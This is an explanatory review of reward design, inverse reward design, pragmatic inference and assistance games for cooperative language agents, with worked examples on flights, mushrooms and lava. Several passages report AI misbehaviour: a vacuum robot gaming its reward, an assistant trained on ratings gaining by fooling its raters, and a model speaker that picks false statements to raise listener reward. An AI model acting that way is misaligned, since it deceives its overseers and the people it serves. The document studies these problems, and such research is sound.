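# Reward Design and the Inference of Human Goals in Cooperative Language Agents

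## Speakers, listeners and hidden goals

Cooperative language agents are programs that use ordinary language to carry out a task with a person or another program. Research on aligning these agents with the people they serve has two main setups. In one, the agent speaks, and training rewards it for how well its listener then does. In the other, the agent listens to a person and has to work out what that person wants, including anything left unsaid. The two setups share most of their mathematics. It comes partly from pragmatics, the study of how people get more from an utterance than its literal meaning, and partly from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward.

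*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) starts with a traveller who looks over the available flights and tells a booking assistant, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." Booking that flight fulfils the request, but a good assistant would also learn something about the traveller's preferences, so that it could choose future flights without being told. Suppose the JetBlue flight was also the expensive one. From the booking alone, the assistant might conclude that the traveller likes paying more. But the traveller said "the JetBlue flight" when "the expensive flight" would have identified the same one, so the airline probably mattered. The assistant should stay unsure about price, since the traveller may well prefer cheap flights, all else equal.

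In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) separate two problems that arise in this case: what a helpful speaker should say, and what the listener should conclude and do after hearing it. The speaker is whoever produces an utterance to change what another party does, and the listener is whoever interprets the utterance and acts on it. An instruction names an action to take, while a description gives the value of some feature. The people Lin and colleagues recorded used both. "i like the flight that is $64" helps with one booking and little else, while "anything but american" remains useful for years.

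### Rewards, true and proxy

An agent is anything that takes actions in some environment. Its policy is the rule by which it picks them, usually a probability for each action in each situation. A reward function gives every action a number, higher for better. Both groups assume a very simple reward function, a weighted sum:

R(a, w) = w · φ(a)

Here φ(a) lists the features of action a (for a flight, features such as carrier, price and number of stops), and w lists the weight the person gives each feature. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The hidden goal is w, which the person knows and the agent does not.

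Sumers and colleagues also work in a setting called a contextual bandit. The agent sees a set of options, picks one and collects the reward, and its pick does not affect the next set of options. They chose this setting because it separates learning what is valuable from planning a sequence of steps. But a bandit cannot represent an action that closes off later ones.

An example with three imaginary travellers shows why w is hard to recover. Each flight has two features, whether it is JetBlue and whether it is cheap, each coded as 1 or 0.

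| Traveller | Weight on JetBlue | Weight on cheap | Expensive JetBlue or cheap American? | Cheap JetBlue or expensive JetBlue? | Cheap JetBlue or expensive American? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | JetBlue | Cheap | JetBlue |
| B | 2 | −1 | JetBlue | Expensive | JetBlue |
| C | 0 | −1 | JetBlue | Expensive | American |

All three make the same first booking, and they part ways as soon as the options change.

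The reward function that expresses what the person wants is the true reward. What the agent actually gets is often a proxy reward: a formula that somebody wrote down or, in language tasks, an utterance standing in for one. The gap between the two can be wide. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, retell a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt. Its best policy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, for ever. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, find the same trouble in ordinary engineering, where BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, gives degenerate results when a system optimises it directly. Reward design is the job of choosing a proxy on which an agent will do well by the true reward. (The reverse inference, from the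 proxy back to the true reward, goes by the name of inverse reward design.)

### Reading a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the older way to recover a hidden goal, and it needs no language. The algorithm takes a person's observed actions and searches for a reward function that would make those actions optimal or nearly optimal. The usual version allows for mistakes by assuming that a person whose reward function has weights w picks action a with probability proportional to exp(β · R(a, w)), where β measures how reliably the person takes the better option. When β is zero, the choices are random, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the best option. The algorithm then uses Bayes' rule to update a probability distribution over w after an observed choice.

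If we apply this to the three travellers, with β set to 1 and each traveller equally likely beforehand, the JetBlue booking moves the probabilities to about 30% for A, 39% for B and 30% for C. The algorithm has learned very little, and it now slightly favours B, who likes JetBlue and likes paying more. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, which Sumers and colleagues call a fundamental problem. More bookings would help, if the traveller is willing to make them.

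### Reading a meaning from words

The Rational Speech Acts framework, from cognitive science, applies the same reasoning to utterances. It consists of three equations, in which u is an utterance and w is whatever state of the world the speaker knows and the listener wants to know:

Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ 𝓛(u, w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(β · U(u, w)), where U(u, w) = ln L₀(w | u)

Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

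The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values on each line are scaled to add up to 1. The literal listener uses only conventional meaning, given by 𝓛(u, w), which is 1 if u is true in state w and 0 if it is false. The speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right state, and β again sets how strictly the speaker follows this preference. For each state, the pragmatic listener multiplies how likely the speaker would have been to choose the utterance by the prior P(w), the probability of that state before anyone spoke.

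In *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, Degen (2023) works through the classic example. Alex had four cookies, and someone who knows how many Alex ate says, "Alex ate some of the cookies." Most people take this to mean that Alex did not eat them all, though "some" is literally true even if Alex did. Suppose the available words are "none", "some" and "all", each number of eaten cookies from zero to four is equally likely at the start, and β is 1.

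| Cookies eaten | Prior | Literal listener, after "some" | Chance that the speaker says "some" | Pragmatic listener, after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.0625 |

The last row matters most. If Alex ate all four, the literal listener would reach the right answer with probability 1 on hearing "all", but only 0.25 on hearing "some". The speaker is therefore four times as likely to say "all", which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In the other states where "some" is true, it is the only true word available, so the speaker always says it. On hearing "some", the pragmatic listener weights the four states 1, 1, 1 and 0.2, which gives "four" a probability of 0.2 / 3.2, or about 6%. With a stricter speaker (β = 3), this drops to about half a percent.

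The inference also depends on what else the listener believes. Someone who knows that Alex finishes every plate will still think, after hearing "some", that the cookies are probably all gone. The inference should also weaken when the speaker is badly informed. Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, tested this on fifty people recruited online. Participants read, for instance, that Laura had received three letters, had looked at one, two or all three, and reported that some had checks inside. They then divided $100 in bets on how many of the letters contained checks. People bet less on three than on two when Laura had looked at all three letters, but this difference disappeared when she had looked at only one or two. The main comparison leaves out trials in which the participant did not accept the story about what Laura knew. This seems fair, because the theory is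 about what listeners infer when they do accept it.

The experiment shows that a pragmatic listener needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given goal or given knowledge would speak or act. The listener's extra conclusions come from that assumption, so if it is wrong, they are wrong too. A mismatch between the human model and how people actually behave is called misspecification.

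In the flight example, let w stand for the traveller's weights instead of a number of cookies. Traveller C, who does not care about airlines, would more naturally have said "the expensive one", so the words "the JetBlue flight" are evidence against C, which the booking alone did not provide. A and B both remain possible. Lin and colleagues wanted their assistant to reach this conclusion, but they acknowledge that the method has limits. When somebody says "i like the cheap jetblue flight", the airline may be a lasting preference, or it may just be the easiest way to identify one row of the list.

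### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raised two objections to using inverse reinforcement learning to build helpful machines. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be. Second, and more fundamentally, the method assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but a person can teach better by explaining the steps and showing where the spare beans are than by silently making a cup of coffee.

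Their alternative is a two-player game with one shared reward that only the human player knows. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and most later authors call it an assistance game. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, describe a round in three steps. The human sees the goal and acts. The assistant sees that action, but not the goal, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. The human's action both earns reward directly and gives the assistant information about the goal, but the action that earns the most reward directly may not be the most informative one.

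In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. If she were acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that expects her to act as if alone, and has no other information, will infer from this that she prefers staples, but not by how much, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she is close to indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

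*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) puts the pragmatic listener inside this game. In its simulated kitchen, the person wants soup, but the robot believes she wants salad, which needs spinach. She does not correct the robot, but waits a turn. A robot that reads her actions literally never works out the right dish. The pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted salad would have added the spinach, much as the cookie listener reasons about the missing "all", and helps with the soup. With four recipes and a fairly reliable simulated person, the pragmatic approach produced the right meal 97% of the time, against 46% for standard inverse reinforcement learning. With a very erratic simulated person, the figures were 29% and 24%. The simulated person followed the model that the pragmatic robot assumed, so these figures measure the benefit of a correct human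 model, but not whether real cooks fit that model.

Chatbots mostly learn what people want differently, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard procedure in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Annotators see a prompt x with two responses and mark the better one. A reward model r learns to score responses so that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Further training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Many of these methods treat the prompt and response as the context and action of a contextual bandit. The score can again be a weighted sum of features, though the features now come from inside a neural network and number in the thousands.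 The identification problem also returns, because the preference probabilities depend only on differences in reward and so stay the same if a constant is added to every score.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the human in this kind of training as an outside source of feedback. The annotator's rating is listener feedback, a training signal for a speaker that comes from the listener's choice, success or rating. In an assistance game, the human acts in the same environment as the assistant and has a stake in the result. Laidlaw and colleagues conclude that an assistant that learns from ratings can gain by fooling the raters, and that it has little reason to ask a clarifying question if they judge each reply on its own. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, add that approval of a single output tends to neglect later consequences.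 In the assistance game, the reward depends on the human's true goal, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling its partner and can gain overall by asking a well-chosen question.

These advantages of the game are theoretical. Training an assistant this way requires goals and a human model to play the person's part, and Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant that misunderstands how people communicate could do badly with real people. Solving the game also takes far more computation. The assistance game seems to move the main risk of error from the annotators' judgement to the human model, which may or may not be an improvement.

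### What "value alignment" means here

In this research, value alignment means only that the agent recovers a person's reward function well enough to act rightly in new situations. The recovery need not be exact, since doubling all of traveller A's weights, for example, would leave A's preferences unchanged. Lin and colleagues, who built the FLIGHTPREF data set from people playing a booking game, therefore scored their system mainly on whether it could use its estimated weights to pick the right flight from new sets of options.

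This is much narrower than human values at large. Leike and colleagues define the problem as getting an agent to behave in line with its user's intentions, and they consider only one agent and one user. They explicitly set aside whose preferences should count and how to weigh one person's preferences against another's. *The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games assume a person has a utility function to estimate. Allowing for uncertainty about which function it is does not allow for the possibility that there is none. The paper also objects that both methods turn facts about how people behave into norms for how a machine should behave. The objection has little force against the flight and mushroom-picking experiments of Lin's and Sumers's groups, because the experimenters wrote the reward function and gave it to the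 participant. For the same reason, success in those experiments cannot answer the objection.

The evidence on speakers and listeners comes from several kinds of study, each with its own limits. Proofs and simulations show how ideal partners would act if the model of the human were accurate. Experiments with people test whether human speakers resemble that model, usually using goals the experimenter made up. Controlled tests put a language model in the listener's place and compare its guess with a known answer. Training experiments reward a speaker when its listener succeeds, then examine how the speaker's language has changed. Trials of whole assistants come closest to ordinary use, but many rely on user simulators, which are language models that play the user. Trials with real users may have no written reward function to check the result against.

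## Theory: choosing words as designing a reward

A person giving advice and a person programming a robot must both choose something now, a sentence or a formula, that will make another party act well later. Sumers and colleagues built their model on this similarity. Their speaker chooses words as an engineer chooses a reward function, and their listener can infer the speaker's goal from the words. Both parts of the model come from earlier work on rewards that involved no language.

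### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function one should give to an agent that learns. They assumed a probability distribution over the environments the agent might live in, and a fitness function F that scores its whole history h in an environment. Fitness plays the part of the true reward. The best proxy is the reward function r that makes the average fitness as high as possible when the agent learns from r alone:

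best proxy = argmax over r of E[F(h)]

A proxy reward can work better than F itself, as a simulation by Singh and colleagues shows. A creature lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for every time step on which it is not hungry, and nothing for drinking, but it cannot eat while it is thirsty. Out of 3,240 reward functions, the best one penalized the creature a little more for being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) than for being hungry alone (−0.01). Every reward function that beat the best purely hunger-based one contained some penalty for thirst, but those that made it very attractive to be free of thirst led to low fitness. The thirst penalty helps because the creature has a limited ability to learn and a limited life, and would otherwise be slow to discover the value of drinking.

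*RDA* (2026) restates the problem with an instruction as the target, and its system searches for a reward function that trains a policy whose behaviour matches the instruction. The reward function is then a proxy for the instruction, whereas Sumers and colleagues treat the speaker's words as a proxy for the goal in their head.

### Inferring the true reward from the proxy

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) moved the limitation from the agent to the designer. In its example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function with only terrain made up of dirt and grass in mind. The robot later meets lava, which the function does not properly account for, and drives straight through it.

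Their remedy is to treat the formula as evidence about what Alice wants. Let w be the true weights, v the proxy weights she wrote, and M the training environment she had in mind. Let φ(v, M) be the average feature totals of the routes that a robot takes in M when it optimizes v. The model is:

Likelihood: P(v | w, M) = exp(β · w · φ(v, M)) / Z(w)

Normalizing constant: Z(w) = Σ exp(β · w · φ(v′, M)), summed over every proxy v′ that the designer could have written

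Posterior: P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) · P(w)

A designer is more likely to write a proxy the more it produces truly good behaviour in the training environment, and β measures how good she is at choosing such proxies.

The inference goes wrong without the normalizing constant Z. Suppose the only two possible proxies send the robot one step along dirt or one step across grass, and Alice wrote the first. Candidate A values dirt at 1 and grass at 0, while candidate B values both at 2. With β = 1, the numerators are e¹ = 2.72 for A and e² = 7.39 for B. These alone would favour B, even though a designer with B's values would have no reason to prefer either proxy. Dividing by Z gives e / (e + 1) = 0.73 for A and 0.5 for B. If the two candidates were equally likely beforehand, A's probability is now 59%.

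No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava total in φ is zero for every proxy. Two candidates for w that differ only in their lava weight therefore have the same numerator and the same Z. The robot's odds between them stay the same after it sees Alice's formula, whatever lava weight the formula contains.

In practice Z takes a lot of computation, because each term in the sum requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. In the first, they summed over a random sample of proxies. In the second, they worked out how a robot would behave in training under the proxy, treated that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and ran ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on those demonstrations.

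Uncertainty about lava does not protect the robot by itself. Imagine that a shortcut over one lava cell saves four steps, that each step costs 1, and that the lava weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward takes the shortcut. *Inverse Reward Design* instead has the robot draw a sample of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior and pick the route ξ with the best worst case:

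ξ = argmax over routes of min over i of wᵢ · φ(ξ)

The shortcut now scores 4 − 10 = −6 relative to the detour, so the robot takes the detour. In the experiments, taking the minimum separately at each step worked better than taking it over the whole route, where a single sampled set of weights has to contain the worst case for every terrain at once. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, since adding a constant to the features can change which route looks safest. The average features seen in training worked best as the reference point, possibly because the test maps resembled the training map.

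In simple grid worlds, robots that planned this way reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only fifty raw measurements for each cell. The method still worked well when Alice's proxy was a linear function of those measurements. It did much worse when the proxy depended on a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. No human designers took part, so these results show what follows if the model of the designer is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold.

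One variant, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), gets more evidence from the designer by having the program ask her to choose from small sets of proxies, selected to be as informative as possible. In the paper's example, Alice has trained a flight-booking program that correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, but she forgot to penalize overnight flights. The program offers her two proxies, one that would book a $6 overnight flight and one that would book an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, which reveals a preference missing from her reward function. In tests with simulated designers, asking small questions led to better choices in new environments than posing one large design problem, after as few as five questions. But no question about the training environment can reveal the weight of a feature absent from it, such as lava.

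Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment, then combine the proxies by multiplying their likelihoods. They tested the method with people, who adjusted sliders to design rewards for a grid world and a robot arm. Designing separately took 51.4% less time on average than writing one formula for all the environments. In environments that nobody had designed for, it also reduced the gap between the resulting plans' reward and the best possible reward by 69.8%. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features.

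### From formulas to words

To apply this to language, put the speaker in the designer's place and an utterance in the place of the proxy. The literal listener takes the robot's place. In the bandit setting, a state s is simply the set of actions on offer. If π(a | u, s) is the probability that the listener picks action a after hearing u, the present value of the utterance is the reward the listener can expect right now:

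U_present(u | s, w) = Σ π(a | u, s) · R(a, w), summed over the actions in s

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the average reward of what the listener picks equals w multiplied by the average features of those picks. The exponent of the inverse reward design likelihood contains this same quantity, with the visible state as the training environment.

Speakers usually care about more than the visible state, however, and Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, added a term for states that nobody has seen yet:

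U_future(u | w) = Σ P(s′) · U_present(u | s′, w), summed over all possible states s′

The horizon H is the number of decisions the listener will take on the strength of one utterance. The first of them happens in the visible state and the other H − 1 in random ones, so the average value per decision is:

U(u | w, s, H) = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

When H is 1, the speaker supervises a single choice. As H grows, the speaker is increasingly teaching a listener who will act alone. The speaker picks utterance u with probability proportional to exp(β · U), as in the Rational Speech Acts framework, except that U measures the listener's reward rather than the accuracy of the listener's beliefs.

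After an instruction, the literal listener takes the named action if it is available and otherwise picks at random. After a description, such as "green is worth +2", it rules out all weights that conflict with the description and keeps its prior over the rest. It then picks action a with probability proportional to exp(3 · expected reward of a), where the fixed value 3 sets how consistently it takes the better option.

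### The mushroom patch

The standard example is an expert advising a mushroom forager. A mushroom's reward is the value of its colour plus the value of its texture.

| | Green (+2) | Red (0) | Blue (−2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotted (+1) | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Solid (0) | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Striped (−1) | 1 | −1 | −3 |

Each patch contains three different mushrooms out of the nine, so there are 84 possible patches, all equally likely. Suppose the forager is looking at a spotted red, a striped red and a solid blue mushroom, worth 1, −1 and −2, and the expert may say only one thing.

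The instruction "take the spotted red one" has a present value of 1. In the future, a spotted red mushroom turns up in 28 of the 84 patches, or one third. In the other two thirds, the literal listener picks at random. The nine rewards sum to 0, so the eight other mushrooms are worth −1/8 on average, and the future value is:

(1/3) · 1 + (2/3) · (−1/8) = 0.25

The description "green is worth +2" doesn't help in this patch, because nothing in it is green. The listener has no information about other features, so it expects 0 from each of them and picks at random. The description's present value is therefore (1 − 1 − 2) / 3 = −0.67. In other patches, the listener gives each green mushroom a weight of exp(3 · 2), about 403, and any other mushroom a weight of 1. Green mushrooms are worth 2 on average, and the rest −1.

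| Green mushrooms in the patch | Number of patches | Chance of picking a green one | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 45 | 0.995 | 1.985 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.999 | 1.996 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The average of the last column, weighted by the number of patches, is 107.3 / 84 = 1.28. Over H decisions, the instruction earns a total of 1 + 0.25 · (H − 1) and the description earns −0.67 + 1.28 · (H − 1). These totals are equal when H − 1 = 1.67 / 1.03, or about H = 2.6. The instruction is therefore better if the forager will visit two patches, and the description is better if it will visit three or more.

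The same arithmetic gives the values of the expert's other options. The table shows the average reward per decision. The present value is also the value at H = 1.

| Utterance | Present | Future | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 4 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| "Spotted is worth +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
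| "Spotted is worth +2" (false) | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| "Blue is worth −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| "Green is worth +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.08 |

At H = 1, the instruction is slightly better than any other utterance. The best utterance is a false statement about spots at H = 2 and H = 3, and a true statement about green from H = 4 onward.

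### When descriptions win

The simulations repeat this exercise for all 84 starting patches and for horizons from 1 to 10. At H = 1, a speaker limited to instructions reaches the theoretical maximum of 1.75, the average reward of the best mushroom in a patch. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021), which attached the same set of rewards to colours and shapes, a perfectly rational speaker limited to descriptions came close to this, reaching 1.67.

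The small patches make descriptions look more effective here. With three mushrooms in a patch, some description often singles out the best one, but this gets harder as the patch grows, whereas an instruction can pick out the best of all nine. When Sumers and colleagues put five mushrooms in each patch, the advantage of instructions at short horizons grew.

Instructions do worse than descriptions at longer horizons because, in this world, an instruction's future value is always a quarter of the named mushroom's reward. Even "take the spotted green one" has a future value of only 0.75, while a single description can achieve 1.28, nearly three quarters of the maximum. The speakers in the workshop paper by Sumers and colleagues could use both kinds of utterance, but used only descriptions once H exceeded 2. In the starting patch plotted in the paper, the speaker draws attention to the spotted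 red mushroom at short horizons, warns against blue at middle horizons, and talks about green at long horizons, even though green has no bearing on the visible patch.

### Working back from the words

A pragmatic listener who knows the horizon applies Bayes' rule to the speaker model, just as the robot did to Alice's formula:

L₁(w | s, u, H) ∝ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(w)

A simplified version of the mushroom example shows how much this can add. Suppose the speaker can only give instructions, always names the best mushroom in view and breaks ties at random. Suppose also that the listener knows H = 1. Each of the six features could be worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, which makes 15,625 combinations, all equally likely beforehand. After "take the spotted red one", the expected values become +1.11 for spotted, +0.46 for red, 0 for green, −0.46 for blue and for solid, and −0.65 for striped. A listener who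 always picks the mushroom with the highest expected reward earns 77 / 84 = 0.92 on average in future patches, compared with 0.25 for the literal listener given the same instruction.

If the speaker always names the best visible mushroom, the literal listener's future reward averages only 1.75 / 4 = 0.44 over the 84 starting patches, which leaves a lot of room for pragmatic inference to improve it. After a well-chosen description, the literal listener's future reward is already 1.28. This fits the workshop simulations, in which pragmatic inference helped most when the speaker had a short horizon and was not trying to teach anything general. A pragmatic listener still learns more from a description than a literal one does. On hearing that green is worth +2, it infers that no texture is likely to be worth −2 or +2, since a far-sighted speaker might have mentioned that texture instead.

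These gains depend on the listener assuming the right horizon. Suppose the listener in the simplified example wrongly assumes that the speaker has an endless horizon. Such a speaker would name the best of all nine mushrooms, so the listener concludes that red is the best colour and spotted the best texture. It then has no reason to prefer green to blue, and its future reward falls from 0.92 to 39 / 84 = 0.46, which is still better than taking the instruction literally. The mistake did more harm in the full simulations, where speakers could also use descriptions. Sumers and colleagues set the speaker's horizon to 1 and varied the horizon that the listener assumed, up to 10. A listener who assumed a longer horizon, which is one case of misspecification, generalized too broadly and earned less than the literal listener.

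Their answer is to infer the horizon as well. The listener considers several horizons, gives each a prior probability, and adds up the results:

L₁(w | s, u) ∝ Σ S₁(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w), summed over H

Whether the speaker gives an instruction or a description helps the listener infer the speaker's horizon, H. With the true mushroom weights, suppose that the only available utterances are "take the spotted red one" and "spotted is worth +1", that H is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and that β is 10, as in the simulations. For a near-sighted speaker (H = 1), the first table column gives the instruction a value of 1.00 and the description 0.77, so the speaker gives the instruction 91% of the time. For a far-sighted speaker (H = 4), the values are 0.44 and 0.62, and the speaker gives the instruction only 14% of the time. The listener should therefore be 86% confident that H is 1 after hearing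 the instruction, and 10% confident after hearing the description. The full model makes this inference for every combination of weights at once. In the simulations, which used six possible horizons between 1 and 10, its inferences were more cautious than those of a listener who knew the horizon, but they avoided the losses that came from assuming a wrong one.

The same reasoning can apply when the hidden information is not a goal. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) had people place identical-looking keys on trays to help a player guess which door each key opened. Both knew that the player wanted to reach some fruit, but only the designer knew which key opened which door. A model in which designers anticipate the player's inferences correlated with their placements at 0.95, compared with 0.32 for a model that only minimized walking. Pragmatic reasoning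 improved the fit to players' behavior much less, from 0.91 to 0.95.

### What the model assumes

The listener in this model knows what every word means. "Spotted" picks out the same mushrooms for both speaker and listener, and "+2" is on a scale they share. Ordinary speakers say things like "the spotted ones are pretty good", and the equations apply only once "pretty good" has been turned into a number. The listener also needs a complete list of the utterances the speaker could have chosen, because the normalizing constant sums over them. The simulations used 39 utterances (nine instructions and thirty descriptions). Open-ended language has no such list, so any practical system would have to approximate one.

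A linear reward can't represent cases where the value of one feature depends on another, such as a texture that is a good sign on red mushrooms and a bad sign on green ones. Mindermann and colleagues simulated a designer whose true reward contained such interactions. A program that assumed a linear reward became confident about the weights but still chose badly in new environments. A program that allowed for interactions did well, even though it only asked about linear proxies.

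The speaker can make only one utterance and doesn't see how the listener reacts. A real guide could say that green is good and blue is bad, watch what the forager picks, and correct a misunderstanding.

The assumption that the speaker does not care about truth affects the predictions most. In the table of mushroom utterances, "spotted is worth +2" scores higher than the true "spotted is worth +1" in every column, because a listener who expects more from spots follows the advice more consistently. In the 2021 simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a speaker who only wanted to inform always picked a true fact at random, and the listener earned 0.54. A speaker who maximized the listener's reward in the visible state told the truth 36% of the time. This raised the reward in that state to 1.28, but over all possible states the listener earned 0.52, slightly less than with the random truths, because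 its beliefs were distorted.

When the same speaker had to consider all nine objects at once, it made true statements 53% of the time, and a perfectly rational version always did. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that the need to generalize pushes speakers towards the truth. That seems right, but the result also depends partly on the scale of values the speaker could use. The best statement was the true one that green is worth +2, which was the highest value available. If the scale had included +3, falsely saying that green is worth +3 would have worked slightly better.

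The assumption limits what a pragmatic listener can infer, because a speaker who exaggerates freely gives the listener little reason to take a number at face value. After hearing that spotted is worth +1, the listener in the model still thinks +2 is quite possible. If real speakers mostly tell the truth, which experiments with people would have to test, this listener loses information that a literal one would have kept. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, later modeled a speaker who values both the accuracy of the listener's beliefs and the reward of the listener's actions.

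## Theory: when a hidden goal can be recovered

The expert in the mushroom patch gives one piece of advice and then plays no further part. In an assistance game the human and the agent both keep acting, so the agent can go on learning about the hidden goal from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by six components:

M = ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of possible states of the world, and A_H and A_R are the sets of actions available to the human and to the robot (the agent). T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible goals, and R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is the reward that both players receive when the goal is θ. Both players know P₀, the probability distribution over starting states and goals, but only the human sees θ. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count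 for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ.

A solution is a pair of policies that earns the most reward on average. This is the best the human and the assistant could do if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Real people and assistants usually can't agree in advance, so if several pairs are equally good, each player may follow a policy from a different pair.

### Solving the game

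The problem becomes much simpler once we fix a human model. If the human's choice depends only on the visible state and the goal, she is effectively part of the robot's environment. What remains is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which a single agent plans without seeing the whole state. Here the unseen part is θ, and the human's actions are clues to it. After each action, the robot updates its belief b:

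b′(θ) ∝ π_H(a_H | s, θ) · b(θ)

where π_H is the human model. Inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which π_H describes an expert acting as if alone.

A human who wants to teach, however, will also take the robot's belief into account, and the robot's plans depend on how she acts. For cooperative games in general, where each player may have private observations, the known algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier, because θ is the only private information. They imagine a coordinator who does not know θ and who, at each step, gives the robot an action and the human a rule for choosing an action given each possible goal. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with |S| · |Θ| hidden states, and some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

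But the coordinator has |A_H|^|Θ| · |A_R| options at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) uses the example of a kitchen where each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. Two possible recipes give 4² · 4 = 64 options, and ten give more than four million. The paper's algorithm works out the human's best action for each goal directly, since she knows the goal and the algorithm has the robot's planned responses. It then has to search over only the robot's four actions, and the paper proves that the resulting policy is still optimal. The method also allows for a human who makes mistakes, provided that her choice probabilities depend on the long-run value of each action. Exact POMDP algorithms are still exponential in the number of actions, so exact solutions are practical only for small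 games.

### Different goals, same behaviour

Even with unlimited computation, the human's behaviour may not contain enough information to identify the goal. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much information the behaviour contains when the robot has unlimited data, there are finitely many states and actions, and every state is reachable. They considered three models of the human: a perfect optimizer, the noisy chooser whose probabilities are proportional to exp(β · value), and a person who maximizes reward plus a bonus for keeping her choices random.

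For the last two models, behaviour determines the reward function except for two kinds of change. The first moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average. Suppose an action leads to room A or room B with equal probability. Rewards of 1 and 1 produce the same behaviour as rewards of 101 and −99, since both average 1. The second, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function of the state. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = 10 in one room only, this adds 9 for entering the room and subtracts 10 for leaving it. If the person leaves at the next step, the loss of 10 is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain.

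Neither change matters as long as the robot stays in the same environment and the human model is correct, because all the candidate reward functions then rank policies the same way. If the human is a perfect optimizer, the robot can recover the best policies but generally not the ranking of the others.

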